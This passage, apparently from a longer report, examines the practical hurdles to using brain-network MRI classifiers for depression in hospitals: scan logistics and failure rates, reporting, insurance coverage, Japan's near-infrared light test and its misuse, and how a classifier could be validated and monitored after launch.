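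Doctors may well go beyond the approved use, because they know the index came from research on depression and a patient's score is hard to ignore. This happened in Japan with an earlier light-based brain test, which health insurance covered only as an aid to diagnosis. In 2016 the Japanese Society of Mood Disorders warned that some patients were being told they had depression or bipolar disorder based on that test alone.

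Misuse would also spoil the real-world data (data from ordinary care) that PMDA says companies will need to obtain second-stage approvals. Suppose the marker agrees with 70 percent of the diagnoses that psychiatrists make without seeing it. If they see the index first and change their diagnosis to match it in a third of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 80 percent, although the marker is no more accurate. Hospitals can prevent this by having psychiatrists record a diagnosis before the software reveals the index.

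On balance, the first stage is a reasonable way to let hospitals study a marker, provided they treat it as a study. Patients should know that the index has no established meaning for their care, and the data should include people with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The arrangement's main weakness is that it may never end. Under the passage of the 2017 notice that Sakai quotes, companies are to apply for a wider claim "as necessary", with no deadline, so a product could stay on sale for years with an index that nobody has shown how to use.

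## Fitting a brain-network test into hospital work

If a regulator approved a depression classifier for diagnosis and Anna's psychiatrist wanted to use it, her hospital would have to find an available scanner, get a usable scan, run the software and put the result where the psychiatrist would see it, and someone would have to pay. Few psychiatric services have done any of this, because they rarely use scans to make a diagnosis.

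### Ordering the scan

Anna would not normally have an MRI. Psychiatrists usually order one only when something suggests a physical cause, such as a tumour. In 2008 NICE, which advises England's health service, recommended against routine MRI or CT scans even for a first episode of psychosis. An old scan in Anna's record wouldn't help either, because hospitals usually take pictures of brain anatomy. Leming and colleagues note that functional scans are still mainly for research.

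The most useful account of resting-state fMRI in everyday hospital work comes from brain surgery. *Integration of resting state functional MRI into clinical practice* (Leuthardt, Guzman and colleagues, 2018) describes 232 scanning sessions with 191 patients at Washington University in St. Louis. Most of the sessions were for tumours. Software, probably the forerunner of Cirrus, mapped areas for movement, language and other functions.

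The hospital wrote standard order forms so that surgeons and radiology staff would agree on what a request meant. Staff booked each patient into the first free slot and tracked the case in a calendar until it was finished.

The resting scan took 12 minutes of a session that lasted about an hour. A surgical patient needs most of the other images anyway, so the resting scan adds little time. Anna would need a whole appointment for the test, with safety questions, positioning and an anatomical scan that the software uses to locate her brain regions. If that took 30 minutes, 16 patients like her would fill a scanner for an eight-hour day. Where there is a queue for MRI, they would take slots from patients whose scans already affect their treatment.

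Access also depends on where Anna lives. In *Translational network neuroscience*, Fekonja, Forkel and colleagues (2025) contrast the advanced scanners at research centres with the standard ones at hospitals. They also describe even larger gaps between countries, but give no figures for waiting times or costs.

### Scans that fail

Some people can't be scanned because they have an unsafe implant or can't bear the confined space. Others are scanned, but the recording is unusable. In St. Louis, 28 of the 232 sessions failed (12 percent, although the paper gives 13). Movement spoiled 14. In six, something distorted the signal, such as a child's dental braces or blood left by a recent operation. In the rest, the software could not align the brain with its atlas, there was a technical fault, or no usable map emerged.

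Anna is unlikely to have blood in her brain from a recent operation, but she might well move during the scan. Leuthardt and colleagues say that patients moved because they fell asleep, had involuntary movements or forgot the instruction to keep still. Anna saw her psychiatrist partly because of poor sleep, so she could easily doze off. A classifier may also need stricter limits on movement than a surgical map does, because a surgeon can check a doubtful area during the operation.

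Hospitals can reduce these failures. For task fMRI, *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning* (2026) recommends practice in a mock scanner, better head support, shorter or repeated runs, and rescanning when the quality is inadequate. The same measures should help with resting scans, but they all take staff time. Sedation may leave a surgeon's map usable, but it is a poor solution for Anna because the depression classifier was trained on people who were awake and looking at a cross.

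If every scan had a 12 percent chance of failing, only 1.4 percent of patients would have two failed scans. The true figure would be higher, because a patient who was restless during the first scan will probably be restless during the second.

### From the scanner to a signed report

In St. Louis, trained staff retrieved each scan from the hospital's image archive and ran it through the mapping software. They checked how far the patient had moved and whether the functional and anatomical images lined up. Processing took 30 minutes to an hour, and staff had to review the maps before the system would return them to the archive. Some cases failed because the anatomical scan was missing or somebody had used the wrong scanner settings.

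So the computing could be finished on the day of the scan. Anna's result might still be late if the only person who can run the software is on holiday, or if the developer runs it on an outside server, as ATR did when it scored Hiroshima University's scans. To use an outside server, the hospital would need a data-protection agreement, a way to remove Anna's name from the files, and a reliable way to match the returned score to her. Fekonja and colleagues list incompatible systems, varying file formats and privacy rules among the obstacles to moving such data.

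Surgeons received their maps in the navigation system they already used for operations. Anna's psychiatrist works mainly from the patient record and may never open the image archive, so the score has to appear in the record. It should come with the software version and any warning about movement during the scan.

It is less obvious who should sign the report. In St. Louis a radiologist interpreted the resting-state maps together with the patient's other scans. A radiologist could report on Anna's anatomy and confirm that the recording met the quality limits, but not that 0.63 was the right score. Her psychiatrist can judge whether the score fits her history but probably can't judge the recording. It would make sense for the radiologist to sign for the scan and the psychiatrist for its interpretation. The hospital also has to decide in advance who will call Anna if the scan shows an unexpected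 tumour.

### A simple measurement that doctors rarely used

Leming and colleagues describe a survey, published in 2019, of 193 European centres. MRI was already routine, with 90 percent using some form of it to diagnose dementia. In 75 percent of the centres, radiologists rated the images by eye on a standard scale, but only 5.7 percent regularly used software to measure brain volume.

A doctor can easily understand that a patient's hippocampus is smaller than normal for their age. In a 2019 survey, the most common reasons centres gave for not using such measurements were that they had no access to the software and that using it took extra time. Use has probably grown since then, but the survey is good evidence that a result that doctors understand can go unused for practical reasons. A connectome test would also need an additional scan.

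### Two lists of obstacles

Fekonja and colleagues name nine roadblocks between brain-network research and patients. Leming and colleagues, who reviewed computer-aided diagnosis from brain images more generally, list 17 barriers. The table matches each roadblock with the closest of these barriers.

| Roadblock in Fekonja and colleagues | Closest barriers in Leming and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Too little theory linking network measures to brain biology | No consistent biological markers for many disorders |
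| Networks that are hard to build, interpret and validate, especially for one patient | Models that fail on new scanners or groups; outputs that users can't verify |
| Unequal access to MRI, and protocols that differ | Research scans that clinics don't normally perform |
| Difficulty sharing data | Disorganised databases; incomplete or mislabelled records |
| Too little computing power and expertise | High computing requirements |
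| Poor collaboration between disciplines | AI experts who work apart from clinicians |
| Weak links with industry, and slow regulatory approval | Prototypes that nobody turns into usable products; regulatory approval |
| Busy clinics and untrained staff | Clinicians' lack of time and technical skill |
| Ethics and law, including consent, privacy and data ownership | No separate entry |

Leming and colleagues also list problems outside the nine roadblocks, including telling similar diseases apart, funding studies of implementation, and monitoring a model after approval. Another is the lack of a business model. They ask, "Who does the value accrue to, and who pays for it?"

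The black-box problem is part of one of the 17 barriers. It isn't one of the nine roadblocks, although the first roadblock, the missing link between network measures and biology, also makes results hard to interpret. Both lists are expert judgement, and neither team counted how often each obstacle had stopped a hospital from using a model.

Fekonja and colleagues mostly recommend better tools, shared data, training and collaboration, whereas Leming and colleagues think adoption is poor mainly because there is a lack of evidence that the models meet an important clinical need. The products that have reached the market support the second view. Of the 82 AI products for brain imaging that the FDA had approved by April 2023, 58 processed or managed images, 22 moved urgent cases up the queue and only two were for diagnosis. Most of these products helped radiologists with work they already had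 to do. Better data sharing alone would not give Anna's psychiatrist a reason to order a scan.

### Why clearance does not bring payment

American hospitals bill for procedures using codes published by the American Medical Association. The two main codes for functional brain MRI, 70554 and 70555, cover scans in which the patient performs tasks or looks at images. Code 70555 is for sessions in which a doctor or psychologist has to run the testing. Neither code covers a scan without a task or a diagnosis calculated from such a scan. A company can apply for a temporary code for a new technology, which lets hospitals report the test and insurers track its use. Insurers don't have to pay for the test, however.

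Coverage is a separate decision from FDA clearance. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness. It also expects the doctor who orders a test to use the result to manage the patient's specific problem.

Private insurers often require more than regulatory approval. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, long used five criteria for new technologies, one of which was regulatory approval. The others were enough evidence to judge the effect on patients' health, a net improvement in health, results at least as good as those of established alternatives, and the same benefit outside research settings. BrainSee received FDA authorisation without a study showing that patients did better, so its authorisation alone would not have met these criteria.

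A company can make clearance easier by claiming only that its test measures connectivity, but insurers may then object to paying for a measurement with no stated use in treatment. Japan's "brain circuit index" has the same problem.

The value of a test depends on how often it improves care. Suppose each scan and score costs $500 and changes treatment for one patient in five, raising the average chance of recovery among everyone tested by 2 percentage points. The insurer would then pay for 50 tests, or $25,000, for each additional recovery. It might accept that price, but it would first want a trial showing the gain was real, and no brain-network classifier for depression appears to have such a trial.

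### What professional bodies advise

No major professional guideline appears to recommend a brain-network classifier for diagnosing a psychiatric disorder. According to Leming and colleagues, the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 report found that studies of brain structure kept identifying different regions, and concluded that models from the laboratory were not ready for clinics. Recent assessments are no more enthusiastic. McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger (2025), in *Why doesn't neuroimaging work in Psychiatry?*, write that fifty years of brain imaging have had surprisingly little direct effect on everyday practice.

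Large health systems are still gathering evidence. *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders* (2026) maps the research on brain tests for several mental disorders for the US veterans' health system. It was meant to guide research policy and possible demonstration projects, which come well before routine use. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, offers a roadmap for clinical trials.

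Until a guideline recommends the test, an insurer can easily refuse to pay for it.

### Japan's test with near-infrared light

In Japan, insurance already covers one brain test for depression. The test shines near-infrared light through the scalp and skull to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain while the patient does a 60-second word task. It needs no MRI scanner. Masato Fukuda (福田正人), a psychiatrist at Gunma University, reviewed the test's history as a possible model for MRI in *気分障害補助診断法としての MRI についての NIRS をモデルとした実用化システム開発研究* (2014).

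The calculation is much simpler than a connectome classifier's. Software averages the signals from 11 channels over the front of the brain and finds the midpoint in time, or centre of gravity, of the rise in oxygenated blood. A midpoint before 44 seconds suggests depression, and a later one suggests bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

In April 2009 the test became the first psychiatric procedure in Japan's "advanced medical care" scheme, which lets patients pay for a new technique while insurance covers the rest of their care. A health ministry document from March 2009 put the patient's charge at ¥13,000. In 2011 *Nature* accepted that the doctors were sincere but objected that nobody had reproduced the results across different clinics. Tokyo University Hospital quoted this criticism in its reply, *先進医療についての Nature 誌の記事への補足解説*.

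In a later, larger study, researchers at seven hospitals recruited 673 patients and 1,007 healthy people, set the cut-off with data from one hospital and tested it at the other six. The rule correctly classified 74.6 percent of people with depression and 85.5 percent of those with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Unlike most studies of brain-network classifiers, this one compared disorders that doctors confuse in practice. In another report, *精神疾患の早期診断に有用な NIRS 検査法の標準化と普及*, Fukuda says these results led to insurance coverage in April 2014.

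Fukuda acknowledges the study's limits. The final result came from only 185 patients, all with a firm diagnosis, so it included none of the difficult cases for which a doctor would most want help. The researchers also left out older people, those with very mild symptoms and anyone whose measurement had failed. Many participants were taking psychiatric drugs, and the researchers did not examine the effect of blood flow in the skin.

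Insurance covered the test under strict conditions, which the Japanese Society of Mood Disorders attached to its statement of November 2016. The patient had to be in treatment for depression already and have a feature, such as resistance to treatment or signs of another disorder, that made it necessary to consider bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. A neurologist or neurosurgeon at the hospital first had to rule out physical disease. A specially qualified psychiatrist could then use the result to help make a diagnosis. Insurance paid for a repeat only if the patient's condition had changed and at least a year had passed.

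The fee was ¥4,000 if the psychiatrist helped provide emergency psychiatric care in the region and ¥2,000 otherwise. Even the higher fee was less than a third of what patients had paid in 2009. Hospitals also had to meet staffing requirements. The government's 2024 registration form requires at least two experienced full-time psychiatrists, one of them trained at a national centre, as well as a neurologist or neurosurgeon, a laboratory technician and a maintenance plan.

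These rules did not prevent misuse. In 2016 the society warned that diagnosing patients from the light test alone, without an adequate clinical assessment, broke the insurance rules and the basic principles of medicine. It said the test result was only one piece of evidence.

The test's accuracy figures show why the society was right. Suppose 100 patients are being treated for depression, but 20 of them actually have bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The test would flag about 17 of those 20, but also about 20 of the 80 who do have depression. If doctors relied on the test alone, they would misdiagnose more than half of the patients it flagged.

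It may do worse than that in ordinary practice. Nakamura and Nagamine (2025), in *Accuracy of functional near-infrared diffuse optical spectroscopy to aid in the differentiation*, report on patients in hospital diagnosed by their psychiatrists during normal care. The test agreed with the psychiatrist in 44.0 percent of bipolar cases and 38.2 percent of depression cases. The psychiatrists did not use a structured research interview, so some of their diagnoses may have been wrong. But one would expect such a drop when a test moves from patients with clear diagnoses to everyone else.

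Insurance conditions also have little force when patients pay their own bills. In a 2021 notice, 東京警察病院 (Tokyo Metropolitan Police Hospital) offers the test outside insurance for ¥6,600. It requires a referral, presents the test as an aid and posts the result to the patient's own doctor, which is a reasonable safeguard. The Japanese Society of Mood Disorders was more worried about clinics that sell treatment. In *わが国の保険医療における rTMS療法の適切な導入に向けて* (2019), it complained that some private clinics used test results and reasoning of their own to justify magnetic stimulation of the brain, taking advantage of desperate patients and families.

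The light test still seems to be covered, since the registration form appears in the 2026 guide to Japan's fee schedule. An MRI test would be harder for a small clinic to offer. But the light test's result is a single time in seconds, and some doctors still treated it as a diagnosis, so there is little reason to expect that a good explanation would prevent misuse of an MRI test.

### Checking the test before and after launch

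Japan also requires hospitals to report on the light test every year. On the 2024 form, hospitals give the number of tests they performed and each patient's diagnosis before and after the test. This is more monitoring than many diagnostic tools receive. It could reveal a hospital where the diagnosis changes suspiciously often after the test, but it can't show whether the new diagnosis was better than the old one.

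Before adopting the depression classifier, a hospital would need to check it on its own patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 72 percent to within 10 points, the hospital would need about 78 people with depression. If 30 percent of the clinic's patients have depression, it would have to scan and carefully diagnose about 260 patients. At 200 tests a year, this would take more than 15 months.

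The scanner might have changed by then. Leming and colleagues mention an archive from two American academic medical centres that covers 37,311 patients over 25 years, with images from 954 scanners. That averages 39 patients per scanner, half the number of people with depression needed for the check, though a few machines probably did most of the scanning. By contrast, UK Biobank, a research collection used to develop many models, scans people at four sites with identical equipment.

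One way around these differences is to train a model for each hospital. Fekonja and colleagues think such models could be accurate and quick to put into use, but admit they may not work at other hospitals. For depression, few hospitals would have enough carefully diagnosed patients to train one, and each model would need its own test.

Once the classifier is in use, the hospital could track the share of patients it flags. If 30 percent of patients are depressed and the classifier is as accurate as it was in Hiroshima, that share should be about 45 percent. But in a month with 100 patients, chance alone could move it by 10 points either way, and detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 380 patients. A real change in the patients can also shift the share, for example if family doctors start referring more severe cases. Scanning the same few volunteers before and after a scanner upgrade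 would help staff tell whether the scanner or the patients had changed.

Leming and colleagues cite a proposal for hospital committees that would approve each AI model and oversee it for as long as it is in use. They also suggest central monitoring that doesn't handle patient data directly. A developer that combined results from ten hospitals could spot a fault in its software much sooner than any one hospital could, but would still need local staff to find out whether the cause was a scanner, a protocol or a new group of patients.

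Those staff are hard to recruit. Leming and colleagues found that junior AI researchers at Google, Meta and Microsoft earned base pay of $140,000 to $148,000, while three leading American research hospitals paid postdoctoral researchers $54,000 to $58,000.

Insurers generally pay for testing a patient, not for the volunteer scans and committee meetings used to check the test. The hospital pays for these checks unless the insurer's fee is high enough to include them or the developer's contract covers them. If the checks cost $20,000 a year, they would add $20 to each test at a hospital that performs 1,000 a year, and $100 at one that performs 200.
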